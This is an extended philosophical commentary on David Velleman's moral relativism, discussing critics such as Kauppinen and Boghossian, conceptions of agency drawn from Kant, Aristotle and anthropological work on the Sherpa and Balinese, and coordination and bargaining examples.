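Absolutists can also allow for considerable variety in what people work out. Van Rijsbergen (2025), in *Kantian Universalism in Context*, argues this against Katrin Flikschuh, who interprets Kant as giving people everywhere the same form of moral judgment but allowing the judgments themselves to differ with culture. According to van Rijsbergen, a Kantian can make room for different ways of life without giving up universal principles. A duty to help others, for example, leaves people to judge what would help in their own circumstances.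 So neither the need for indexical guidance nor the variety of customs favours relativism. Perry's idea shows how local norms could guide people, but the argument for relativism also needs Velleman's account of where reasons get their force.

### Ordinary and justified

Kauppinen denies that people justify an action by showing that it is ordinary. He says that the police may ordinarily arrest black people brutally, and "that's just the problem". To make an arrest well, an officer must make it in a way that serves the purpose of arrests, and handling suspects as his colleagues do isn't enough to achieve that.

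Velleman never claims that whatever is common is justified, and he has a fairly good reply. People can criticise an ordinary practice by appealing to ordinary attitudes, as the dissenters do in the community that admires wealth. Most people want the police to keep them safe, resent it when someone hurts them without cause, and recognise the same resentment in others. Brutal arrests conflict with these attitudes even where they are routine. Kauppinen admits that Velleman can accommodate the example if the purpose of arrests is whatever people ordinarily want from them.

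For the same reason, Velleman doesn't have to accept every reason that someone sincerely believes he has. Van Rijsbergen objects to Flikschuh that someone could sincerely believe he ought to rob banks and give the money to the poor, and that this belief wouldn't make the robbery permissible. In Velleman's view, sincerity isn't enough, because the robber must also connect his conviction with attitudes that are ordinary in his community.

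The reply works only if the community has some ordinary attitude that counts against the brutality. Suppose its members mostly despise the people the police arrest, want them to be afraid, and do not regret their pain. The victims see things differently, but they may be few, and their neighbours may have no trouble understanding them. Velleman would then find it hard to say that the officers have a reason to stop. Most people would say that the officers do have a reason, because they are hurting someone, and that the community's failure to recognise this makes things worse. Velleman can say that such communities are unlikely to arise, but Kauppinen's objection is about what would justify the officers if one did.

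### Reasons offered to everyone

Someone who gives a reason may also be speaking to more people than her neighbours. Kauppinen quotes the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote that people who make claims to validity "transcend the provincial standards of a merely particular community". When Kauppinen says that Arendt is admirable for her insight into modern politics, he means to give anyone a reason to admire her. He hopes to convince everyone who is reasonable, which may not include most of his neighbours. If his neighbours aren't convinced, his justification has fallen flat in Velleman's sense, but they may be the ones at fault.

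Velleman can explain part of this. On his view, a reason is complete without any mention of the community, so people who offer reasons naturally don't think about whom those reasons apply to. Similarly, someone who picks up a rock feels that it is heavy, not that it is heavy on Earth. If Velleman were right, we would expect "for us" to be absent from people's thoughts, so its absence isn't evidence for Habermas.

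But when people leave the community out, they often mean that something is wrong for everyone, including people in other countries who see nothing wrong with it, as in Kauppinen's example of torture. James Dreier, an American philosopher, considers how relativists might make sense of such disputes. Two people in different places can disagree about whether something is "here", as long as their conversation determines an area that includes them both. Perhaps "us" can likewise include everyone in an argument. Still, Dreier thinks this kind of relativism would leave some disagreement unexplained.

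Velleman himself once rejected relativism, writing on a blog in 2005 that standards that varied between people "wouldn't be moral standards" but only cultural norms or personal preferences. Philosophy Talk's *How to be a Relativist* made another suggestion in reply. It distinguished whether a norm binds someone from whether others are entitled to hold him to it, which people tend to confuse. An abolitionist may accept a norm against slavery as a norm for everyone, and so be entitled to hold slaveholders to it, even if it doesn't bind them. The slaveholders may in turn be entitled to resist.

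If Velleman adopted this distinction, he could explain why people address their moral claims to the whole world, but he would have to give up the idea that outsiders who tell others what they ought to do are speaking out of place. The abolitionist would probably not be satisfied either, since she thinks slaveholders have a reason to free their slaves, not only that she may treat them as if they had one. Kauppinen doesn't consider his own description of how people give reasons decisive, because people could be wrong to think their reasons hold for everyone. But if he is right about what they think, Velleman can't cite the way people ordinarily justify their attitudes as evidence for relativism.

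### Does relativism refute itself?

Moral relativism doesn't make all truths relative, so it can be true everywhere without contradicting itself. The charge of self-refutation would be more serious if Velleman's account of reasons also covered reasons for belief, and he does say that members of a community converge on what to think as well as what to feel. If evidence had weight only because a community had converged on giving it weight, people elsewhere might have no reason to believe in relativism, however good Velleman's arguments were.

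Boghossian thinks facts about what it is rational to believe can't be relative. Someone who rejects such facts because of an argument assumes that it is rational to believe the argument's conclusion, and so relies on a fact of the kind she rejects. Velleman avoids the problem by limiting his claims to practical norms and calling norms of belief "a different matter".

Boghossian's argument still poses some difficulty for Velleman. He warns that a relativist who admits any universal practical norms will have trouble explaining why moral norms aren't among them. If some norms of belief are universal, an absolutist may ask why norms of action couldn't be. Velleman can answer that beliefs have to match a world that is the same for everyone, and that nothing comparable determines whom to admire or how to live. An absolutist will dispute this answer, but it isn't self-refuting.

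Velleman writes that relativism counsels humility about whether other communities have reason to change. This seems to conflict with his claim that relativism doesn't tell anyone what to do, but the two are compatible if the humility concerns only belief. Someone who doesn't know what reasons people in another community have shouldn't assume that they share her own.

### Absolutism or nihilism again

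Boghossian explains how local customs guide people in a way that could commit Velleman to absolutism. Slurping noodles is polite in Tokyo, but a parent somewhere else may tell a child that it is rude where they are, and mean this as a reason to stop. According to Boghossian, the remark counts as a reason because everyone accepts the universal principle behind "When in Rome, do as the Romans do". He adds that a relativist who treated all of morality like table manners would have to explain why this was the only universal principle. The relativist also could no longer object that universal norms are mysterious or impossible to know, having already accepted one.

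One could easily explain Velleman's examples the same way. If scholarship is a reason to admire someone in Greenwich Village because admiring scholars helps Villagers understand one another, the basic principle seems to be that people everywhere should make themselves understood to those they live with. What they should admire would then depend on local circumstances, as an absolutist would expect.

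Velleman's best reply is that the drive to be understood isn't a principle. The drive explains why scholarship has weight for Villagers, but they don't weigh the drive itself, just as the law of gravitation holds everywhere without itself having weight. When a Villager wonders whether to admire Arendt, she thinks about Arendt's books and doesn't derive her answer from a rule about being understood.

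This differs from table manners, where people do think about what others expect. The difference becomes less clear once someone knows the theory. A Villager who has read Velleman might ask why she should go on caring about scholars, and a natural answer seems to be that she would otherwise find it harder to get along with her neighbours. If that is a reason, people anywhere could have it. Velleman has to say that it explains her reasons without being one of them. That is consistent, but people sometimes conform so that others will understand them, and they seem to be acting for a reason when they do.

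Velleman has a better answer to the charge of nihilism than to the charge of absolutism. Boghossian's comparison with phlogiston depended on the claim that moral codes consist of opinions about right and wrong. Velleman's frame of reference includes shared feelings and habits as well as beliefs, and the drive that makes them important. Surprisingly, Boghossian gives this some support in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*, where he argues that a society could establish a norm without anyone first having moral beliefs, by punishing people who do a certain thing, teaching children not to do it, and encouraging anger at those who do. So a community can have norms before it has a theory of right and wrong.

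In the same paper, however, Boghossian points out that even if human beings were bound by their nature to accept certain moral claims, it wouldn't follow that those claims were binding. The same must be true of claims that everyone in one village accepts. A nihilist can grant everything Velleman says about how the drive moves people and still deny that it gives them reasons. Velleman can only answer that a reason's force consists in nothing more than this. His defence against nihilism is only as strong as his theory of reasons. Someone who thinks that reasons need a different source will conclude that he has explained why people feel bound by their mores without showing that they are bound.

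### From attitudes to actions

Morality requires reasons for acting as well as reasons for admiration. People control their behaviour more easily than their attitudes, so someone who wants others to understand him will usually act in ways that fit his attitudes, preferably those that others would expect him to have. Velleman concludes that a person's reasons for acting are normally his attitudes, especially the common ones. For instance, a cook's reasons for adding sage to a stew are that he wants it to taste better and believes that sage will help.

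Velleman allows for exceptions. Members of a community may all follow a custom whatever they feel, as people do when they applaud a dull speech. Others then explain the behaviour by the custom, and would be puzzled only if someone departed from it without a strong motive. A person may also have strong motives to lie or keep a secret. If he ignored them to be understood by others, he might no longer make sense to himself, and Velleman counts each person as the smallest community that person belongs to.

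If people's reasons for acting are their attitudes, it is harder to see why those reasons should be relative to a community in the sense Velleman needs. With admiration, the same fact about Arendt had weight in Greenwich Village and might have none elsewhere. But members of different communities who act differently may simply have different attitudes to act on. A single rule for everyone, to act in ways that fit one's attitudes, would produce the same differences, and an absolutist could accept that rule.

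Velleman can reply that the attitudes themselves depend on local reasons. Actions would then be relative to communities only indirectly, because people who came to share an attitude would have the same reason to act on it wherever they lived. To show that actions are relative more directly, he has to show that communities differ in how their members get from the facts to an action, not only in how they feel about the facts. In the chapter he added in 2015, he argues that they do, because they have different ideas of what makes behaviour someone's own action.

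## How communities differ in their idea of what it is to act

Someone with a tickle in her throat may cough before she can stop herself, or she may cough on purpose to clear it, and only the deliberate cough is something she does. In the 2015 chapter, Velleman explains the difference by what causes the cough. The tickle causes the reflexive cough, whereas the fact that coughing will bring relief causes the deliberate one, and does so because it is a reason for coughing. He concludes that, on any account of reasons, behaviour must count as the person's own action when a reason causes it because it is a reason.

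For Velleman, what counts as a reason depends on what makes behaviour someone's own. He calls a community's idea of this its conception of agency. To show that these conceptions differ, he compares the theories of action he finds in Kant and Aristotle with what anthropologists have written about other peoples. Both philosophers offered their theories as true of human agents in general, but Velleman thinks each described one local conception.

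### Kant's conception and Aristotle's

Velleman reads Kant's *Groundwork* as follows:

1. A desire can produce behaviour by itself, as when someone is so hungry that she falls on the first food she sees. This is not yet an action.
2. To make the behaviour her own, she has to propose that her desire is a good enough reason for it.
3. A good enough reason is one that any rational agent could recognise as good enough.
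4. She can therefore make the proposal without contradicting herself only if everyone could accept such a desire as a reason for such behaviour. Kant calls this proposing a universal law.
5. She respects her own capacity to be the author of what she does, which Kant calls autonomy. This further motive holds her back if she can't make the proposal consistently.

Kant gives the example of a man who needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise he doesn't intend to keep. If everyone accepted needing money as a good enough reason for a false promise, nobody would believe such promises. On this reading, the man's desire isn't a reason, because he can't consistently propose it as one.

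Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes making, which aims at a product, from doing, which aims at doing well. Velleman takes this to mean that a person who acts aims both to achieve something and to do it well, and that she has to work out by reasoning how to do it well. Someone who ducks by reflex wants only to avoid the blow, while someone who deftly sidesteps it also aims to avoid it well. When Velleman gave the chapter as a lecture, he tried to lecture well, which meant writing a good text and reading it clearly, and which was part of being a good philosopher.

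People sometimes seem to do things badly on purpose, as when they let a child win at tennis. Velleman answers that they are really entertaining the child by pretending to play, and are trying to do that well. This explains the tennis match, but it applies less clearly to someone who sweeps a floor without caring how it turns out. One could say that she aims to sweep well enough, but then "well" means little more than getting the job done.

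Aristotle was concerned with how much anger to show, how large a gift to give or how far to go in joking, and he thought the right amount lay between too much and too little. He called the right amount *kalon*, which primarily means "beautiful". Velleman doesn't believe there is any fact about the right amount apart from what a community has taught its members to see. But an Athenian couldn't make up his own standard, because other Athenians understood what he was doing by working out what he was trying to do well.

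### Peoples who avoid talking about motives

Anthropologists use the phrase "opacity of mind" for a strict avoidance of talk about what people think, feel or intend. Velleman finds it among the Sherpas. When the anthropologist Sherry Ortner asked them why someone had done something, she often got a one-word answer, such as "merit" or "money", or a retort that nobody can see into other people's heads. Michelle Rosaldo reported that the Ilongot rarely describe anyone's personality and don't assign blame by asking whether an offender knew he was wronging someone. The Baining of Papua New Guinea, according to Jane Fajans, are reluctant to speculate even about their own motives. When she asked why a man had done something, they usually said they didn't know about him. They explained behaviour by people's social roles and dealings with one another.

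Velleman connects this avoidance with a different kind of shame. Edward Schieffelin, who studied the Kaluli of Papua New Guinea, described shame there as a situation of powerlessness and rejection, more like being in disgrace. Robert Paul likewise describes shame among the Sherpas as mainly a social status. Such shame has an advantage for people who will always live near one another, because the others can lift a disgrace by agreeing on a payment or on a version of events that saves everyone's face, whereas guilt tends to mark a person permanently. The court that flogged both litigants was trying to bring about such an agreement.

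Schieffelin also reports that when a Kaluli man has suffered a loss and the culprit has disappeared, he may stamp up and down the longhouse yard and yell out the details of his injury, hoping that others will back his claim for redress. Velleman says that the man's reason for stamping is his loss, not his anger. He is acting the part of an injured party, and stamping is how an injured party behaves.

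Velleman doesn't claim that any of these people lack desires or are unaware of them. He argues that Kant makes action depend on a person's commitment to being an agent, as Kant conceives of agents. Sherpas obviously act, and it would be odd if they could do so only by committing to a view of themselves that their upbringing teaches them to suppress. He concludes that they must be committed to some other conception of agency, in which reasons come from the social situation and a person's role in it.

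### Doing things well in Bali

To show that Aristotle's conception is also local, Velleman turns to *Person, Time, and Conduct in Bali* (1966), by the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz. According to Geertz, the Balinese almost never use personal names. They call children by one of four names that give the order of birth, and a fifth child gets the same name as the first. A person's name changes with her place in the family. A woman who has a child becomes "mother of" that child, and later "grandmother of" her first grandchild. Great-grandparents and great-grandchildren call each other by the same word, *kumpi*.

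The Balinese also have ten cycles of day-names, each a different length, running at the same time. The most important are the weeks of five, six and seven days. Since these numbers have no common factor, each combination of the three names returns every 5 × 6 × 7 = 210 days. Geertz thought that people used this calendar to find out what kind of day it was, such as a good one for building or marrying, rather than to measure how much time had passed.

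Geertz concluded that Balinese social life plays down individuals and doesn't build towards a climax. People deal with one another through ceremony, and they act above all to please, in the way that something beautiful pleases. He translated the feeling that keeps them in line as "stage fright", the fear that a performance will fail and the person behind the role will show. Velleman infers that doing something well in Bali means doing it in a formal and pleasing way, even if the immediate aim comes second. Aristotle's agent aims at a different kind of beauty.

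Ward Keeler, another anthropologist, disputed the account of stage fright in 1983. He agreed that the Javanese and Balinese hide many of their feelings, but denied that they regard these feelings as a true self that might break through. A lapse in etiquette makes others question the speaker's integrity and the power of the person he is speaking to. Velleman says in a note that this only underscores the Balinese denial of individuality. Velleman is right about that, but Keeler's description also makes the Balinese seem less foreign, because many people elsewhere fear losing their standing or insulting someone important without having an aesthetic conception of action.

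Geertz's evidence from names and calendars is also rather indirect. English-speaking children call their parents "Mum" and "Dad" but still know them as individuals, and someone who uses a calendar to choose a lucky wedding day can still count the days until the wedding.

### What is constant and what varies

According to Velleman, agents everywhere aim to make their behaviour their own, but what they think this requires depends on their community's conception of agency.

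| Conception of agency | How one makes behaviour one's own | What gives a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's | By proposing one's desire as a reason that anyone could recognise | A desire that one can consistently propose in this way |
| Aristotle's | By aiming to do the thing well | What would be fitting, neither too much nor too little |
| Sherpa, Ilongot and Baining, as Velleman describes them | By playing one's part in a social situation | The situation and one's role in it |
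| Balinese, as Geertz describes it | By doing the thing in a formal and pleasing way | What good form calls for |

Velleman uses this division to answer the nihilist and the absolutist. He argues against the nihilist that anyone who acts is already committed to being the author of her behaviour, so her conception of agency guides her as directions guide a traveller. His reply to the absolutist is that communities apply different conceptions of agency to their circumstances, rather than one shared norm.

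The definition seems circular, since it says that to act is to behave out of a commitment to acting. Velleman replies that a conception of agency can refer to itself and still have content. He uses the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's waiter, who deceives himself by playing the part as if being a waiter were simply a fact about him. A genuine waiter knows that he is one partly because he has committed himself to the role, but the role also guides what he does. In the same way, Velleman says, Kantians can really be Kantian agents and Sherpas can really be Sherpa agents.

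There is also a puzzle about how anyone came to have such a commitment. People could hardly have imagined making behaviour their own before they had ever done it, but they couldn't have done it without being committed to it, and so without already having the idea. Velleman's solution is that conceptions of agency began as something else:

1. Early humans needed to interpret one another's behaviour, and developed shared schemas for doing so. A schema is a form of explanation with gaps to fill in. Aristotle's, for instance, explains behaviour by what someone is trying to do well, and leaves open what that is.
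2. Humans could also look at themselves as someone else would who was trying to interpret them.
3. They began to shape their behaviour to fit the schema, so that others would understand it.
4. By aiming to fit the schema they became agents, and the schema became a conception of agency.

This story would explain why conceptions of agency are local, as languages are, and it links the chapter to Velleman's earlier claim that people act so as to be understood. But he has no direct evidence for it, and it would work equally well if all humans had developed the same schema. To settle whether they did, we have to look at how people interpret one another.

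### Manners or a different way of acting?

Sherpas could consider it rude or dangerous to discuss motives and still rely on motives to understand their neighbours, just as in many places it is rude to ask acquaintances what they earn, though everybody there knows that people work for money. Some of Velleman's own evidence suggests this. Schieffelin writes that the Kaluli avoid attributing feelings to others "even if they have a pretty good idea what they are". When Ortner's informants explained an action with the single word "money", they named a motive.

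This causes trouble for Velleman because he explains conceptions of agency as schemas for interpreting behaviour. On that account, the Kaluli's conception depends on how they understand one another, not on what they say aloud. If they silently work out one another's motives, motives are part of their schema.

The wording of opacity claims is also misleading, because people who make them still pay close attention to other people's minds when they suspect a lie. Rumsey (2013), in *Intersubjectivity, deception and the 'opacity of other minds'*, asks how to understand the claim, which people make in many parts of the world, that nobody can know another person's thoughts. He studied the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea, and Barrett and Saxe (2021) summarise his findings in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* Ku Waru parents and children mention specific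 beliefs and desires much less often than North American ones do, but they talk much more about lying and deceit. In legal disputes, Ku Waru people argue that only God could know why someone did wrong. Rumsey concludes that people invoke opacity to warn one another not to trust what others say about their intentions.

*Think Twice* gives a related explanation of how the Korowai of West Papua talk about inner states. Following the anthropologist Rupert Stasch, it reports that the Korowai are expressing fear of how unpredictable others are and respect for others' freedom to act as they choose, rather than stating a theory about what people can know. People who think of their neighbours this way don't seem to see them only as players of roles.

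The best evidence for Velleman comes from Fiji. Barrett and Saxe describe a study in which Rita McNamara and her colleagues compared indigenous villagers on Yasawa Island with Indo-Fijians and North Americans. The villagers judged accidental harms more severely than the others did. Drawing people's attention to a character's thoughts beforehand influenced the villagers' judgements more than the others'. The villagers evidently could take thoughts into account, but perhaps didn't by default. Such a difference would matter to Velleman even if everyone had the same abilities, because he thinks people rely on defaults to interpret one another quickly.

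### Intention in moral judgement

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested a larger range of communities by reading short stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. The stories described a man who hit someone, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive, and in others he did it by accident or had a motive not to. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

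Across all the societies, an intention or motive made the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-point scale about 5 times as high. The effect varied greatly by offence: the odds rose by a factor of 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only about 1.5 for the food taboo, an effect that was not quite statistically significant. Intention made the most difference in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, the rural Western community. Its overall effect was not significant on Yasawa or among the Himba of Namibia.

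In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, Sperber (2016) doubts that these answers are comparable. The Yasawans gave nearly the same mild rating to every act, including poisoning a well. Sperber suggests that they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story also involved strangers, while nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Clark Barrett replied that much or all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, but that the data were worth having before anyone could explain them. The result for Yasawa is weak evidence, since there were only about thirty participants per society and there is no firm explanation for it.

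Barrett and Rebecca Saxe later argued that the main differences lie within societies. In the 2016 data, societies differed about twice as much in how severely they judged particular kinds of wrong as in how much weight they gave to intention. All of them accepted self-defence and necessity as excuses for hitting someone. Barrett and Saxe conclude that no society ignores mental states in general, but that people everywhere ignore them in certain contexts.

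Many Malagasy believe that incest causes crops to fail and children to die, even if the couple did not know they were related. But Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that the same people distinguish sharply between kicking over a neighbour's bucket and stumbling over it. Either way the culprit must replace a broken bucket, but someone who did it on purpose may have to answer to the village assembly and pay more. Even with incest, informants said that siblings separated at birth were not at fault, though they still expected disaster to follow. An anthropologist who asked only about the disaster might have concluded that intention did not matter to them.

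The Sherpa court may be a similar case. According to Barrett and Saxe, proceedings that aim to restore peace between people who must go on living together often leave intention aside. Village courts in Enga communities in Papua New Guinea do this for accidents and first offences, but they send serious and repeat offenders to formal courts, which require evidence of intent. Americans also think that the victim of an accident should receive compensation whether or not anyone meant harm, and they reserve punitive damages for worse behaviour. An American compensation award therefore doesn't show that Americans have no interest in motives, and the Sherpa court's disregard for motives could likewise reflect its purpose.

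These studies ask people to judge what someone else did, so they don't directly test what makes behaviour a person's own. But they bear on the schemas from which Velleman derives conceptions of agency, because they suggest that people everywhere can interpret behaviour by beliefs and intentions, and that communities differ in when they do so. Sperber adds that Barrett and other researchers found in 2013 that young children in several traditional societies understand that others can have false beliefs. This makes schemas for interpretation rather unlike languages, which children have to learn from the people around them.

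### A Kantian who agrees with Velleman

A Kantian could also reply that Kant's theory is true of Sherpas whether or not they think of themselves in its terms, just as people follow rules of grammar they can't state. Velleman would say that action for Kant depends on a commitment, and people can't be committed to something they don't conceive of. But he thinks people make sense of themselves mostly unconsciously, so he can't easily insist that a Sherpa's commitment would have to show in how Sherpas talk.

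Katrin Flikschuh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, keeps more of Kant than Velleman does. In *Kant's Contextualism* (*Kantian Review*, 2018), she builds on Velleman's idea that reasons for acting are indexical, but she lets only the content of moral judgements vary with context, not their form. Velleman considers the Kantian form itself one local conception among several. Flikschuh doesn't discuss that claim directly, since she cites the 2013 edition of his book, which lacks the chapter on Kant and the Sherpas.

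She adds that agents can reflect on their own standpoint, and thinks this separates her view from relativism. Van Rijsbergen illustrates this with her example of a traveller who arrives in a place where people practise polygamy and is sure that it is wrong. After a while the traveller sees that it works there, and that it might have seemed sensible to someone who had grown up with a large clan instead of ideas of romantic love. The traveller can then accept, without adopting the practice, that the locals have judged properly.

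Besides objecting that sincerity isn't enough, van Rijsbergen points out that Kant doubted whether people could ever be sure of their own motives. This weakens Velleman's use of the ethnography, because Kant still held that people act by proposing reasons that anyone could recognise. An Ilongot who says that nobody can know another's heart might act in the same way.

Even the Kaluli man in his yard seems to be doing something of the kind. He doesn't mention his desires, but he claims that anyone who has suffered such a loss is owed redress, and he expects the people listening to recognise this. He would differ from Kant's agent if he expected this only of the people in the longhouse and not of every rational being. Schieffelin's description doesn't make clear which he expects.

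## What the moralities of all communities have in common

If communities differ in which actions they recognise, in what counts as a reason and even in what it is to act, some of them might have no morality at all. Velleman uses the term "moral black holes" for ways of life that draw no distinction remotely like the one between right and wrong. Absolutists can say that black holes are impossible, because moral norms are in force wherever there are people. Velleman can't say this, so he tries to show instead that black holes are very far from any way of life human beings would be likely to arrive at.

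### Universal and ubiquitous norms

Velleman seems to have found some norms that bind everybody. People everywhere have to interpret their neighbours charitably and be generous in making themselves easy to interpret. To explain why he can still call himself a relativist, Velleman borrows a distinction from the philosopher Sharon Street. A universal norm holds independently of every perspective, but Street pointed out that a norm can hold separately within every perspective without being universal. Velleman calls this kind of norm ubiquitous.

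National laws work in a similar way. Every country might have a law against theft even if no international law forbade it, and if one country repealed its law, theft would be legal there. Velleman's own example is the taboo on incest. People call it a human universal, but he thinks they don't usually mean that a community which permitted incest would be violating a requirement that binds all communities.

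Velleman calls the norms of charity and generosity necessarily ubiquitous, meaning that they are in force everywhere by necessity, not just by coincidence. Reasons get their weight from the drive toward sociality, and people can satisfy that drive only by being charitable and generous, so the two norms hold wherever there are reasons. They still aren't universal, because a universal norm would also bind a creature that had no interest in dealing with others.

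Velleman's moral relativism therefore consists of two claims: there are no universal norms of action, and there is no moral norm that every community must have. He needs the second claim as much as the first because a moral norm that every community had to have would bind everyone, and absolutism would in effect be true. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard hold a view of this kind. They agree that a person's reasons depend on her point of view, but think that some moral judgements hold from every possible point of view.

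According to Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, this may be all the objectivity morality needs. Building on Street's work, he proposes that when people present a moral judgement as objective, they present it as the same from every standpoint, but not necessarily as independent of everybody's attitudes. He also cites experiments in which people treated some moral questions as much more objective than others. In one, participants who classed first-trimester abortion as a moral issue treated it as objective in only 15% of cases, compared with 60% to 85% for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. So when people say that torture is wrong for everyone, as Kauppinen insists they do, a ubiquitous norm might be enough to make them right.

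Velleman denies that any moral norm must exist in every community, but this is hard to reconcile with his view that people can deceive others only occasionally without causing themselves problems. Generosity therefore seems to require people everywhere not to deceive their neighbours habitually, and most readers would call that a moral norm. Velleman could answer that the norm concerns only making oneself understood, but since he won't define morality, he has little basis for excluding it. He might do better to say that the norm is too weak to count as a morality, because it permits any lie as long as people lie rarely enough, and it doesn't protect people outside the community.

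### Shared themes

Although he thinks that no particular morality has to exist everywhere, Velleman believes that every community must have a way of life we could recognise as moral. The difference is easy to miss:

- There is some moral norm that every community must have.
- Every community must have some norms that are recognisably moral.

Velleman accepts that every community has a morality but denies that there is one morality they all share. Similarly, every human community has a language, but it doesn't follow that they all have the same one.

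In his introduction, Velleman describes moralities as variations on some themes, and adds that nothing settles which moralities state the themes and which are the variations. Moralities can have this family resemblance without any theme being common to all of them. For example, if four communities each have norms on three of the themes of harm, honesty, kinship and property, and each lacks a different one, then any two communities share two themes, but no theme appears in all four.

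Velleman gives three reasons to expect such a resemblance among real communities. They concern human nature, how people coordinate, and what people value in one another.

### Human nature

People who want to understand one another can't converge on just any attitudes, because human beings can't help having certain ones. Velleman's list includes an aversion to pain, separation and frustration, a liking for pleasure, company and the fluent use of a skill, an interest in the human face, and an initial dislike of snakes, spiders, blood and the dark. Human nature also determines how each attitude affects behaviour. Someone who admires a person tends to imitate her, defer to her and approve of what she says. A community is therefore unlikely to settle on admiring people whose opinions it rejects and whose interests it disdains, because its members would find one another's behaviour hard to interpret.

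This partly explains why killing someone matters much more than using the wrong fork, although both may violate local mores. A community could do without forks, but every community has to deal with injury and death because its members can't help caring about them.

It doesn't explain why communities should deal with injury and death in ways that we would recognise as moral. Someone can hate their own pain and be indifferent to a stranger's. Velleman also includes the fight-or-flight response on his list, and people seem to enjoy revenge as naturally as they enjoy company. Raiders who admired ferocity and despised the villagers they robbed would have coherent attitudes.

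### The rowing boat and the sofa

Velleman thinks coordination favours the kinder side of human nature. Nobody directs how a community arrives at its mores, and he argues that people who coordinate spontaneously tend to end up with arrangements that benefit everyone involved.

Velleman takes his main example from the philosopher David Hume, who described two people rowing a boat together. Velleman compares them with two people on a tandem bicycle, who are each tempted to ease off and let the other do the work. A rower gains nothing by easing off, because the boat will go round in circles. Both rowers want a level of effort high enough to get them where they are going but not so high that it wears them out. If one such level is obvious, they can settle on it without talking.

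An example with invented numbers shows how the two cases differ. On the tandem, suppose each unit of effort by either cyclist is worth 0.8 to each of them, and the one who makes the effort loses 1 per unit. If both put in 3 units, each ends up with 0.8 × 6 − 3 = 1.8. A cyclist who coasts while the other puts in 3 units gets 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so both are tempted to coast. In the boat, only matched effort counts. Suppose each unit of matched effort is worth 2 to each rower, and each again loses 1 per unit of his own effort. If one rower puts in 3 units, the other gets 2 × 3 − 3 = 3 by doing the same, but only 2 × 2 − 2 = 2 by putting in 2 units and 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 by putting in 4.

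Velleman says the same of two people moving a sofa. If they hoisted it with a block and tackle, each could slack off, but if they lift it by its ends, they have to lift equally fast and high, and they will probably settle on a pace that gets the job done without hurting anyone's back.

The need to coordinate doesn't guarantee this by itself. In the numerical example, each rower does best to match the other at any level, including zero. If one doesn't row, the other loses 1 for every unit he puts in, so two idle rowers can stay idle. Velleman allows for this by saying that the rowers will converge on a good level if one stands out as the level they both prefer. But then much of the benefit comes from their wanting the same thing, and the need to match each other only removes the temptation to shirk.

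Much of social life is more like the tandem. Velleman suggests in a note that people can deal with such cases by punishing nonconformists. If everyone knows that the others will penalise anyone who makes an exception of himself, each person has to think about which rule he would like everyone to follow. Velleman expects people to prefer rules of pro-social behaviour. This works if they all prefer the same rule, but if they don't, the penalties can just as well keep a bad rule in place.

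### Dividing ten

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor studies conventions in situations where people want different things. Her work on unfair conventions uses bargaining games like this one. Members of two groups, the Blues and the Greens, often have to divide 10 units of something between them. Each person may demand 3, 5 or 7. If the two demands total 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything.

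| One's own demand | If the other demands 3 | If the other demands 5 | If the other demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

A 5–5 split is stable, because anyone who asked for more would get nothing and anyone who asked for less would get less. But it is also stable for the Blues always to demand 7 and the Greens always to demand 3. A Green who demanded 5 would get nothing instead of 3, and a Blue who demanded 5 would get 5 instead of 7.

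The groups can reach the unequal split without anyone planning it. Suppose that a share r of the Blues demand 7 from Greens and the rest demand 5. A Green who asks for 3 always gets it, while one who asks for 5 gets 5(1 − r) on average. She does better to ask for 3 if

5(1 − r) < 3, that is, if r > 0.4.

If the other Greens reason in the same way, more and more of them will ask for 3. Once more than five-sevenths of them (about 71%) do, a Blue who demands 7 does better on average than one who demands 5, so the remaining Blues have reason to demand 7 too. Meanwhile, the Blues may be dividing things equally among themselves. They can treat Greens differently only because people can see who belongs to which group, and in O'Connor's view social categories such as gender can play this role in real life.

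The unequal convention has most of what Velleman looks for in a shared way of life. Everyone understands the rule and knows what to expect, and both sides do better than they would if they failed to agree. The important difference from the boat is that the Blues prefer 7–3 and the Greens prefer 5–5. One can't argue that coordination favours 5–5 because it gives the two sides more in total, since both splits add up to 10.

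Velleman claims only that a community's mores are likely to favour mutual benefit over mutual harm, so the example doesn't refute him. But it does show that we can infer very little from his claim about how the benefits will be shared. At most, the cases of the boat and the sofa show that people are likely to find some arrangement that suits them all better than none.

### Valuing other people's awareness

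Velleman's third ground doesn't depend on what people gain by cooperating. Like Kant, he believes that morality has more to do with valuing persons than with promoting their interests or sharing their pain. But he thinks people value persons because of human nature, whereas Kant thinks practical reason requires it.

What they value, in his view, is objective self-awareness. This is a person's awareness of herself as one inhabitant of the world among others, and as someone who is having this very thought about herself. He argues that many things people do depend on it:

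- Someone who plans to hang a picture thinks of herself as a person in the world who will hang it because she has planned to.
- A parrot that could answer questions would still be stumped if an examiner asked it to speak up. It would have to think of itself as a speaker whom someone was having trouble hearing.
- Two strangers may stand in front of the same painting without looking at it together. They begin to do so when each sees the painting as something that the other also sees, and is aware that the other sees it in the same way.
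- A child who lies in bed while his parents talk downstairs knows that they know he is there. Velleman thinks that this is how children learn to keep themselves company, and so to enjoy being alone.

This awareness has no natural end. When two people look each other in the eye, each sees the other seeing him see the other, and so on. Velleman considers this regress harmless. Similarly, a British publisher used to forbid buyers to resell its books without imposing "a similar condition" on the next buyer, and no one was alarmed that the condition could never be written out in full.

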